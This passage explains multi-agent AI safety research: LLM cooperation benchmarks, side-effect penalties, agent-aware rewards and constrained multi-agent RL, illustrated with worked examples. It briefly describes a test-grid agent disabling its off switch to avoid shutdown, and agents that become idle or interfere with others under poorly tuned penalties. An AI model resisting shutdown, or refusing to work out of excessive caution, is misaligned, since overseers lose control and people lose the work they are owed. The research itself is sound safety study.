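Another approach is to make the group's rules public. A newcomer normally has to find out by trial and error which acts the group punishes. Researchers have built an environment with an "altar", an object that agents can visit to see a list of these acts. An altar could protect C if it listed the shortcut and the other agents enforced the rule. But a group that benefits from the shortcut has no selfish reason to list it, and displaying a rule does not reward anyone for enforcing it.

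### Comparing the mechanisms with language models

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, compares four ways of supporting cooperation among language models. It tests existing models and does not train them. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator earns 0.
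- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Both earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they earn 0 and 20.
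- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to contribute. All earn 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a player who lets the other two contribute earns 2.

The four mechanisms were repetition with the same partner, reputation, mediation and contracts. In the reputation games, partners changed every round and each model could see its new partner's recent history. A fuller version also showed the history of that partner's past partners. For mediation and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, the models voted to choose one, and they then decided whether to use it.

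The six models, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The first column of scores averages over all combinations of models. The second shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

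| Mechanism | All combinations | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's history | 0.321 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts worked best in the mixed population, partly because they were easier for the models to use. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when doing so would have helped them, but nearly all players accepted the winning contract. The gap between contracts and mediation disappeared after selection, when the weaker models had become rare. Selection changed only the mix of models, so this result does not show what any of them would learn from training.

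Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, from a score of 0.587 with repetition to 0.321 with reputation, and giving the models more history lowered the score further. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition and the fuller version of reputation can both sustain cooperation among rational players if another round is likely enough. The experiment's 80% chance of another round was well above the threshold. But the models did not use the information in the way the theory requires. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

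Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that typically disappeared after selection as models that occasionally defected became rarer. The scores for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern because each combination ran only three times.

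Everyone affected by a CoopEval game also plays in it and votes on the contract. The benchmark could test for harm to outsiders by adding someone who loses points under some contracts but cannot vote. Comparing the contracts that models write with and without that person's vote would show whether they protect an outsider when their own scores don't require it.

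## Side-effect penalties: from leaving the world intact to leaving others able to reach their goals

With a side-effect penalty, the designer lowers a learner's reward when the learner changes its surroundings in ways its task did not require. This benefits C if the changes would have harmed it, and unlike a contract, it does not require C to sign or pay for anything. Most of this research involves a single learner with its own task, and any outsiders follow fixed habits.

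*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because its objective covers travel time but not puddles. The designer could add a penalty for splashing, but nobody can list every side effect in advance, so researchers have looked for general penalties. Some are designed to preserve what the learner itself can do, without reference to other agents, while others depend on what other agents can still achieve.

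### Counting the states an agent can still reach

An agent crossing a room should not break a vase that stands in its way, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, handle both cases with the same reward:

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far s deviates from s′. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate weight β makes the detour worthwhile. The agent still breaks the eggs, because it would lose its whole reward if it didn't break them.

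An obvious choice for d, how hard it would be to get back to s′, gives every irreversible act the full penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but jams it in a corner for good, while pushing it to the right leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the original arrangement, so with this penalty it took the quicker route.

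Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much the agent has reduced its access to every possible state x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. If the agent needs N steps to get from s to x, R is γᴺ, and if it can never get there, R is 0. With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, only permanent losses count. Jamming the box in the corner rules out every state in which the box stands elsewhere, so the agent with this penalty pushed it to the right.

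### How a bad baseline causes interference

A badly chosen baseline can make the penalty itself harmful. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But when the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. Once the dish is eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it is intact, and the agent is penalized for that loss. Preventing a change that would have happened without the agent is called interference.

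The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing. But it can cause another problem, called offsetting. In a second conveyor-belt grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which undid the deviation.

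The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, in the same step that it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. The table shows what agents did under relative reachability with γ = 0.99.

| Baseline | Sushi | Rescued vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the customer's dish | Left it safe |
| Inaction from the start | Left the dish alone | Put it back to break |
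| Stepwise inaction | Left the dish alone | Left it safe |

With stepwise inaction, it is still unclear what doing nothing means for an agent that is already driving. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

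Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small grids. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces the states with a short list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

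Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The numerator therefore measures how much the action changes the agent's prospects on all the goals, and the denominator puts this change on a common scale.

The goals can be random, and in Turner and colleagues' small grids, five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that broken equipment gets in the way of many different goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals also tends to preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designer should have specified.

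The formula penalizes improvements as well as losses to discourage an agent that is about to be shut down from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch improves the agent's prospects on almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In one of the test grids, an agent with that weaker penalty disabled the switch, while an agent with the full penalty and a model of its environment left it alone. But penalizing every change also discourages desirable ones, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

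*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around and creates or destroys cells. The eight squares next to the agent stay frozen, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building gray patterns or removing red ones. Agents earned nothing for green patterns, and the side-effect score measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The penalty used only one auxiliary goal, which was to make a single number large. A network trained on random exploration produced that number by compressing each view of the grid. The table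 compares agents trained with and without the penalty, using the same learning algorithm.

| Task | Reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build gray patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build gray patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

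The benefit depends on the task. Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. In the three tasks without random yellow cells, it protected the green cells about as well or better, though the agent earned less reward. With the yellow cells, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, because it was penalized for changes it had not caused, as in the sushi restaurant.

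The experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to leave part of its surroundings alone without being told which part, but weaker evidence that it would leave another agent able to finish its work, because green cells have no goals.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, offer a simpler reason to preserve options, which is that the designer may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase cannot hold flowers. They add a reward for the agent's ability to complete a future task it does not yet know:

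β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps task i would take from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step.

On its own, this reward also leads to interference. The agent takes the sushi because some future tasks might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's state s with s′, the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing since the start. In an environment without chance events, Vᵢ(s) becomes

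min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

A task that would have become impossible anyway now adds nothing to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by keeping it possible.

The paper also defines precisely when an agent has an incentive to interfere. It has one if some policy would earn more than doing nothing once the reward for the current task is removed and only the added reward remains. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the version with the baseline creates no such incentive when there are no chance events.

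The agent without the baseline interfered once per episode in the sushi restaurant, while the agent with it never did. Both avoided side effects in the other small grids. Larger problems required a neural network to estimate the values, and the results were less reliable. Agents with the network still caused about one side effect per episode in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with three for an agent without the added reward.

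The paper reverses the earlier advice about stepwise baselines. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In a baseline that runs from the start, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

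But the same baseline led agents to put a rescued vase back on the belt, a situation the 2020 experiments did not include. Closing the door and breaking the rescued vase both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. At least with discounting, neither of the two inaction baselines encourages closing the door without also encouraging breaking the vase.

### Rewarding the agent for what others can do

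All these methods measure what the learner itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count the prospects of other agents instead. In their basic setting, the learner finishes its task and then others use the environment. Its reward at the final step is

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s)

At earlier steps it is just α₁ · r. Each V is a value function giving the return somebody could expect if the learner left the environment in state s. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The list may contain several guesses about one person's goals or a function for each of several people, so the designer does not need to know who will come next.

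Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". When α₁ = 1, α₂ acts as the weight w on other agents' returns from earlier sections. The learner works only for others if α₁ = 0. If γ = 1 and the value functions describe the learner's own future tasks, the formula becomes the future-task reward without a baseline.

The paper proposes several variants:

| Variant | What it adds to the learner's own reward |
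|---|---|
| Worst case | The lowest V(s) among all the value functions with a nonzero probability |
| Losses only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state |
| Separate weights | The expected return of each agent i, multiplied by its own weight αᵢ |
| Worst-off agent | Only the smallest of those weighted returns |
| Acting at the same time | At every step, the weighted sum of the rewards the others are expected to receive |

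The basic version both rewards help and discourages harm, since any improvement in others' prospects raises the learner's reward. The variant that counts only losses is closer to a side-effect penalty. It uses the starting state as its baseline, so it would penalize the learner for damage it did not cause, such as a flood. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave other baselines to future work.

The main experiments took place in Craft-World, a grid inspired by Minecraft. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. A selfish learner left with the key, so the next agent could not finish its task. With a positive weight, the learner returned the key on its way out. At higher weights, it left the key near the entrance for the next agent and carried extra wood and a spare hammer to the factory. The next agent could have fetched these itself with the same effort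 or less, so the total return was highest at a middle weight.

In a second version, both agents worked at the same time, and the other agent followed rules that the researchers had written.

| Weight on the other agent | What the learner does | Learner | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
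| Above 1 | Waits for the other agent to finish | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The lower threshold is 1/90, because the learner loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90. This is the same ratio of gain to loss that set the threshold for the shortcut. The upper threshold is 1, because the learner loses 8 points by waiting and saves the other agent 8.

A separate experiment used no estimates of anyone's return. To account for others, the learner's reward included only the proportion of five later users who could still get the key to a mail room. When this proportion had a weight of 1, the learner left the key in the nearest place, which two of the users could reach. With a weight of 5, it chose a place that four could reach, and with a weight of 25, it walked to a distant common area open to all five.

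### A corridor, a box and a key

A small example shows how an agent-blind penalty, which considers only what the learner can do, can disagree with an agent-aware one, which considers others' goals. Learner A starts at the left end of this corridor:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A | floor | cardboard box | hook with key | storeroom |
| **Bottom** | wall | floor | floor | floor | wall |

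A must carry the key into the storeroom once and finish there. A loses 1 point per step. Walking through square 3 crushes the box, and going around it through the bottom row takes 2 more steps. A can leave the key in the storeroom or use 2 more steps to go back out, hang the key on the hook and return. C arrives later and cannot enter the storeroom. C gets 6 points if the key is on the hook and 0 otherwise, and has no use for the box.

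The agent-blind penalty here is relative reachability with γ = 1 and β = 10, applied once at the end. A state consists of A's position, the key's location (on the hook, in the storeroom or with A) and the condition of the box. A can stand on 7 squares while the box is whole and on 8 once it is crushed, so there are 7 × 3 + 8 × 3 = 45 states. Crushing the box makes the 21 states with a whole box unreachable, so the penalty is 10 × 21/45, or about 4.7. Leaving the key in the storeroom makes no states unreachable, because A could always fetch it.

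The agent-aware reward adds C's return to A's with a weight of 1.

| What A does | Steps | C's return | Agent-blind reward | Agent-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushes the box, keeps the key | 4 | 0 | −8.7 | −4 |
| Crushes the box, returns the key | 6 | 6 | −10.7 | **0** |
| Goes around, keeps the key | 6 | 0 | **−6** | −6 |
| Goes around, returns the key | 8 | 6 | −8 | −2 |

With the agent-blind penalty, A spares a box that nobody wants and leaves the key where C cannot get it. With the agent-aware reward, it does neither. A larger β would not help C, because the penalty for moving the key is zero. With γ below 1, moving the key would carry a small penalty because A would need a few steps to bring it back, but the penalty would be just as small if C could walk into the storeroom. Attainable utility preservation has the same limitation, because its Q-values also describe only what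 A can do.

The agent-blind penalty does have the advantage of needing no information about C. If the box mattered to someone the designer had never thought of, only that penalty would have protected it.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

An agent-aware reward needs estimates of how well others will do. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, proposed that the learner use its own experience. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action in each state. At every step, their method also constructs a state in which the learner and the other agent have swapped places, and uses the same network to estimate what the learner could earn there. A second network, which chooses the learner's actions, is trained toward

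k · (own value) + (1 − k) · (value in the other's place)

The constant k measures selfishness. At k = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and at k = ½ both values count equally.

In the first experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept operating. If the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot's reward had no term for the cat, but a less selfish robot harmed the cat less often because it had learned that being hit was bad for itself. The less selfish robot also learned more slowly, because it had to keep avoiding the cat instead of making the room safe by getting rid of it.

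In the second experiment, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, their second 0.9, their third 0.8 and so on. If the robot took all nine, it would earn 5.4 points and the human would earn nothing. If they split the batteries five and four, they would earn 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 together. Returns were most equal at k = ½. At k = ¼, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

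The method works only if others want roughly what the learner wants. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not be. In the corridor, an A that imagined itself in C's place would want to get into the storeroom, because A earns its own reward there. Bussmann and colleagues suggest, among other things, counting only negative rewards from the other agent's position. This could plausibly work for physical damage, which is bad for most agents, but it would not reveal that C needs the key.

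The experiments also avoided some practical difficulties. The researchers wrote the procedure for swapping places by hand, and it worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The method accounted for only one other agent at a time.

### Guessing what others want

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume a probability distribution over others' goals but do not show how to obtain a realistic one. They suggest observing the environment, running simulations or asking many people. They acknowledge that a mistaken distribution could make a harmful policy look safe.

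If A is unsure whether C needs the box, A's better route through the corridor depends on how likely that is. Suppose that, with probability p, C needs the box intact as well as the key, and earns nothing without both. If A crushes the box and returns the key, C's expected return is 6(1 − p). If A goes around, C gets 6, which is a gain of 6p. Going around takes A 2 more steps, so it is worthwhile when 6p exceeds 2, or when p exceeds one third.

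Under the worst-case variant, A would go around the box for any p above zero. This protects C's unlikely goals as well as its likely ones, but if the designer listed every conceivable goal, A could do very little, because almost any action would ruin one of them. No variant protects a goal that is missing from the list.

A partial remedy is to use both kinds of penalty, which Bussmann and colleagues consider complementary. In the corridor, adding the agent-blind penalty of 4.7 to the agent-aware reward makes A go around the box and return the key. C gets its key, and anybody who wanted the box still has it. But A takes 8 steps, compared with 4 without any penalty.

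Even a designer who has described the agents' goals accurately has to compare points that different agents earn on different scales. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say the caring coefficients could correct for this in principle, but that appropriate values may be hard to find.

### When the penalty stops the work

An agent can avoid most side effects by doing nothing, so a heavy penalty may leave it idle. In Turner and colleagues' small grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode. Ending the episode also reduced the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal to zero, which made the penalty equal to its weight, λ. The agent earned 1 − λ for finishing, and when λ was above 1, it never finished. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious when the final penalty weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights they stopped moving.

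A reward for others' prospects can have a similar effect. If the learner receives others' expected return only when it finishes, and that return is negative, it may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the designer can remove this incentive by penalizing the learner for every step, provided that future rewards are not discounted and the learner can always finish.

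Researchers usually prevent idleness by tuning the penalty's weight, β. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent complete its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent becomes useful, so that any early mistakes come from too much caution.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent minimizes side effects while keeping its return within a fixed amount, called the slack, of the best it could achieve on its task. In the corridor, A's best plan takes 4 steps. With a slack of 2, A can go around the box or return the key, but not both. The slack ensures that A gets its work done but does not limit C's loss, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for side effects that threaten safety.

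*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a proposed action and their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The method automatically raises the penalty's weight after a bad outcome and lowers it after a harmless one.

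Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target, as long as enough caution eventually prevents them. They report substantially fewer ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, with little loss of reward. The method controls which action an agent takes without retraining the model. It could protect outsiders if one of the overseers scored the effects on them. But the guarantee would be of little use where doing nothing is harmful, as it is for the driver on the winding road.

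### When helping one party hurts another

A learner that gives weight to several agents may have to choose between them. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' grids, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through the garden. Agent 1, the learner, gives agent 3 the same weight as itself.

With no weight on agent 2, the learner walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. At that weight, keeping agent 3 out of the garden is worth 200 points to the learner, which easily outweighs the fence and agent 3's extra steps. Agent 3 ends up worse off because the weight on agent 2 is so large.

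In another grid, several agents want to play with a doll, and the learner decides where to leave it. With the basic reward, the learner moves the doll closer to most of them. With the worst-case variant, it minimizes the distance for the agent farthest from the doll. With the losses-only variant, it leaves the doll in place because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

The losses-only variant gives up a gain for the majority to avoid a loss for one agent. It is the safest of the three for anyone already well placed, but it does nothing for agents who started far from the doll. The designer has to choose between these variants, and that choice is about fairness. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the weights can also be misused, because a negative weight would train the learner to make others worse off.

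### When others learn too

*Be Considerate* assumes that everyone except the learner follows a fixed policy. But if C learns that the key is always on the hook, it may stop carrying a spare, and a missing key would then harm C more than A estimates. C might also learn to rely on A for work C could easily do itself. Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to account for other agents' reactions, since it starts from the current situation at every step. But A would still need to predict those reactions to know how much its next action will harm C.

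Two considerate learners can also delay each other. In Craft-World, a learner with a weight above 1 prefers to let the other agent use the key first. If both agents had such a weight, each would wait for the other, and both would lose a point for every step they waited. With weights below 1, each would want to go first, but whoever got the key would still return it.

With several learners, each agent's penalty also needs a baseline that accounts for the others. In the earlier case, either A or B alone would have ruined C's work, so a comparison with the inaction of just one of them would miss C's loss. A penalty based on the inaction of the whole group would count the loss, but the designer would then have to decide how to divide it among the learners.

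## Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo: a limit on harm in place of a penalty

Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo is a set of simulated robots that learn to move without crashing. The designer sets a limit on how much harm is acceptable, and the agents learn to earn as much reward as they can within it. With a side-effect penalty, the designer would instead have to decide how heavily to weigh harm against the task.

### Keeping cost separate from reward

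The benchmark comes from Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. They model the problem as a constrained Markov game, in which each step produces a cost as well as a reward. With a single cost, the agents have to

maximize J(π) subject to K(π) ≤ d

Here π stands for the policies of all the agents, J is their expected return, K is the expected sum of their costs over an episode, and d is the limit. Researchers call policies feasible if they meet the limit.

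Both sums discount later steps, so they can understate late damage. With γ = 0.99, the value Gu and colleagues used, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a crash at the start. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) adds up costs without discounting, so a violation counts the same whenever it happens.

In Gu and colleagues' version, all agents share one reward, but each agent can have several costs, each with its own limit. An agent's cost at any step depends only on the state and its own action, but other agents can raise its later costs by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may disrupt traffic and put other cars in danger soon afterward.

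In the benchmark, several agents control different parts of each robot's body. The last robot below belongs to a companion suite, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite.

| Robot | An agent's cost is 1 at any step when | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | The robot is within 1.8 meters of a wall or topples over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | The same | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | The robot is within 9 meters of a moving bomb | 5 |
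| Two arms fitting a peg into a hole | The peg gets too close to a danger area | 30 |

### Small steps within the limit

Gu and colleagues' first algorithm, multi-agent constrained policy optimization or MACPO, relies on an upper bound for each agent's cost after an update:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν · (sum of all agents' policy changes)

The predicted change comes from data that the agents gathered with their old policies. The prediction becomes less reliable as the policies change, and the last term allows for that error. Suppose the limit is 1.5, the current cost is 1.2 and the predicted change is 0.1. The new cost will stay within the limit if the last term is at most 0.2. The agents share that 0.2, so if one agent changes its policy a lot, the others can change theirs less.

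Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agents play several episodes, and neural networks estimate how each action affects later rewards and costs.
2. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order. Each takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made.
3. Each agent looks for the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps its predicted cost within the limit and its new policy close to the old one.
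4. If an agent still ends up over its limit, it makes a small change aimed only at lowering its cost.

Gu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of this procedure, the return never falls and no expected cost ever exceeds its limit, even during training. The proof assumes that the first policies already meet the limits and that the effects of actions on reward and cost are known exactly. It also requires a restriction on how much a policy can change in any state.

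The algorithm that Gu and colleagues actually ran does not meet these conditions. It started from unsafe policies, estimated the effects from samples and restricted only the average policy change. If the biggest effect of any one action on the cost is 1 and γ is 0.99, then ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)², or 39,600, and the 0.2 in the example would allow a total policy change of only about 0.000005, measured as a KL divergence. In the MuJoCo experiments, they allowed each agent an average change of 0.0065, more than a thousand times as much.

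### A penalty that adjusts itself

The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, turns the limit back into a penalty, but the penalty's weight changes during training. The agents maximize

J(π) − λ(K(π) − d)

The weight λ, which is never negative, is called a Lagrange multiplier. Zheng and colleagues give the standard rule for updating it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(K(π) − d))

The constant η sets the step size. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, until the penalty for harm exceeds the reward the agents gain from it. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the agents can pursue reward more freely. Gu and colleagues use a variant in which each agent has its own multipliers.

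*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time than MACPO on most of the difficult tasks but does not guarantee that agents stay within the limit.

### What the robots learned

Gu and colleagues compared the two constrained algorithms with IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which ignore costs, and ran each five times. Both constrained algorithms soon met the limits and brought costs to zero or nearly zero. The other three largely violated the limits. MACPO reduced costs more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which early in training did not always solve the constrained problem exactly.

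Safety reduced reward somewhat, since neither constrained algorithm scored higher than HAPPO on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally scored higher than MACPO, and it beat the unconstrained MAPPO on the Ant tasks.

A more recent comparison is less favorable to MACPO. In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) tested both algorithms on newer tasks in which robots must move at a target speed. They also tested their own method, Co2PO, in which agents predict danger and warn each other by posting their positions and intentions on a shared board. The table gives averages over the speed tasks, with three runs of each.

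| Method | Best return within the limit | Final cost | Highest cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, ignores cost | 866 | 525 | 855 |
| HAPPO, ignores cost | 1,023 | 536 | 792 |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 79 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 231 |

MACPO has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but its cost peaked at 79, compared with 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Co2PO earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian by tolerating violations early in training. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but they would have harmed an outsider present during training.

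Patel and Truong also tested robots that have to reach several goals in a shared space. They say no method met the limit on these tasks by the end of training, but they also report returns within the limit for them. These are hard to reconcile, so the speed tasks are the better evidence.

### The shortcut under a penalty and under a limit

The case of A, B and C shows how a limit differs from a penalty. Let q be the probability that A and B take the shortcut. They earn 10 from the shortcut and 8 from the long way, so their expected reward is 8 + 2q. C loses 6 whenever they take the shortcut, so C's expected loss is 6q.

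With a penalty of weight w on C's loss, A and B maximize

8 + 2q − 6wq = 8 + (2 − 6w)q

The threshold is one third, as before. Below it they always take the shortcut, and above it they never do.

With a limit of 1.5 on C's expected loss, they maximize 8 + 2q subject to 6q ≤ 1.5. The best q is ¼, so they take the shortcut one time in four and earn 8.5 on average.

No fixed weight reliably produces this result. At exactly one third, every q earns the team the same 8 points, and at any other weight the team moves q to one extreme or the other. A Lagrange multiplier moves back and forth around one third. In the table below, η is 0.02, and the team switches completely to the better route after each update.

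| Update | λ | Better route | C's loss | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | Shortcut | 6 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.42 | Long way | 0 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.39 | Long way | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.36 | Long way | 0 | 0.33 |

The cycle then repeats. C's loss averages 1.5 over the four updates, but none of the four policies has that expected loss. If the designer stopped training at the first update, the team would always take the shortcut. Real algorithms change policies more gradually, which should reduce these swings, but the designer still needs to measure C's expected loss under the final policy.

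The value around which λ moves also measures how much A and B would gain from a looser limit. They would gain a third of a point for each additional point of expected loss that the designer allows C to suffer.

A limit on expected loss still allows the team to ruin C's work completely one time in four. To keep C from losing more than 1.5 in any episode, the designer would have to limit the loss in each episode separately, which would rule out the shortcut. *Solving Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control With Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) defines safety more strictly, as no violation at all, and reports that many existing constrained algorithms train unstably under this definition. The update rule suggests one reason. If d is zero, the cost can never be below the limit, so λ can rise but never fall.

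### When the designer misjudges the harm

The designer can set a limit by deciding how much C may lose, without comparing C's points with the team's, as choosing a penalty's weight requires. This makes the limit safer when the designer underestimates how much the shortcut earns. If it earned A and B 20 points, a penalty would need a weight above 2 to stop them from taking it, but a limit of 1.5 would still restrict them to taking it one time in four.

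Both methods rely on an estimate of C's loss, but an error in that estimate affects them differently. In the table, C's true loss from the shortcut is always 6. The penalty has a weight of one half, and the limit is 1.5.

| Estimated loss | Shortcut taken, penalty | C's true expected loss | Shortcut taken, limit | C's true expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Always | 6 | Always | 6 |
| 3 | Always | 6 | 1 time in 2 | 3 |
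| 6 | Never | 0 | 1 time in 4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | Never | 0 | 1 time in 8 | 0.75 |

The limit fails gradually when C's loss is underestimated. If the estimate is half the true loss, C's expected loss doubles from 1.5 to 3. The penalty works until the estimate falls to 4, but below that it gives C no protection. With a weight of 1, the estimate could fall almost to 2 before the penalty failed.

The limit and the penalty also give C different incentives to exaggerate its loss. Under the limit, the more C exaggerates, the less often the team takes the shortcut. Under the penalty, exaggerating helps C only if it pushes the estimate past the threshold.

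A limit can also be impossible to meet. In the earlier flood example, C's loss relative to the starting state is at least 4 whatever A and B do, so no policy can meet a limit of 1.5. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, λ would keep rising, and the team's own task would carry less and less weight in training. Measuring C's loss against the inaction baseline instead of the starting state avoids this.

### From a crash to another party's loss

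The costs in Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo measure physical danger, mostly to the robot. A robot that falls over probably also stops moving forward, so the reward already discourages some of what the cost measures. C's loss, by contrast, doesn't reduce the reward A and B receive, so only the limit can protect C.

C's loss is also harder to measure than the distance to a wall, which a simulator can check at every step. Measuring the loss requires a baseline, which comes from either a matching run without the team or an estimate of C's prospects, as in *Be Considerate*. If C is learning too, its return may change for reasons that MACPO's upper bound does not cover, since the bound accounts only for changes in the team's own policies.

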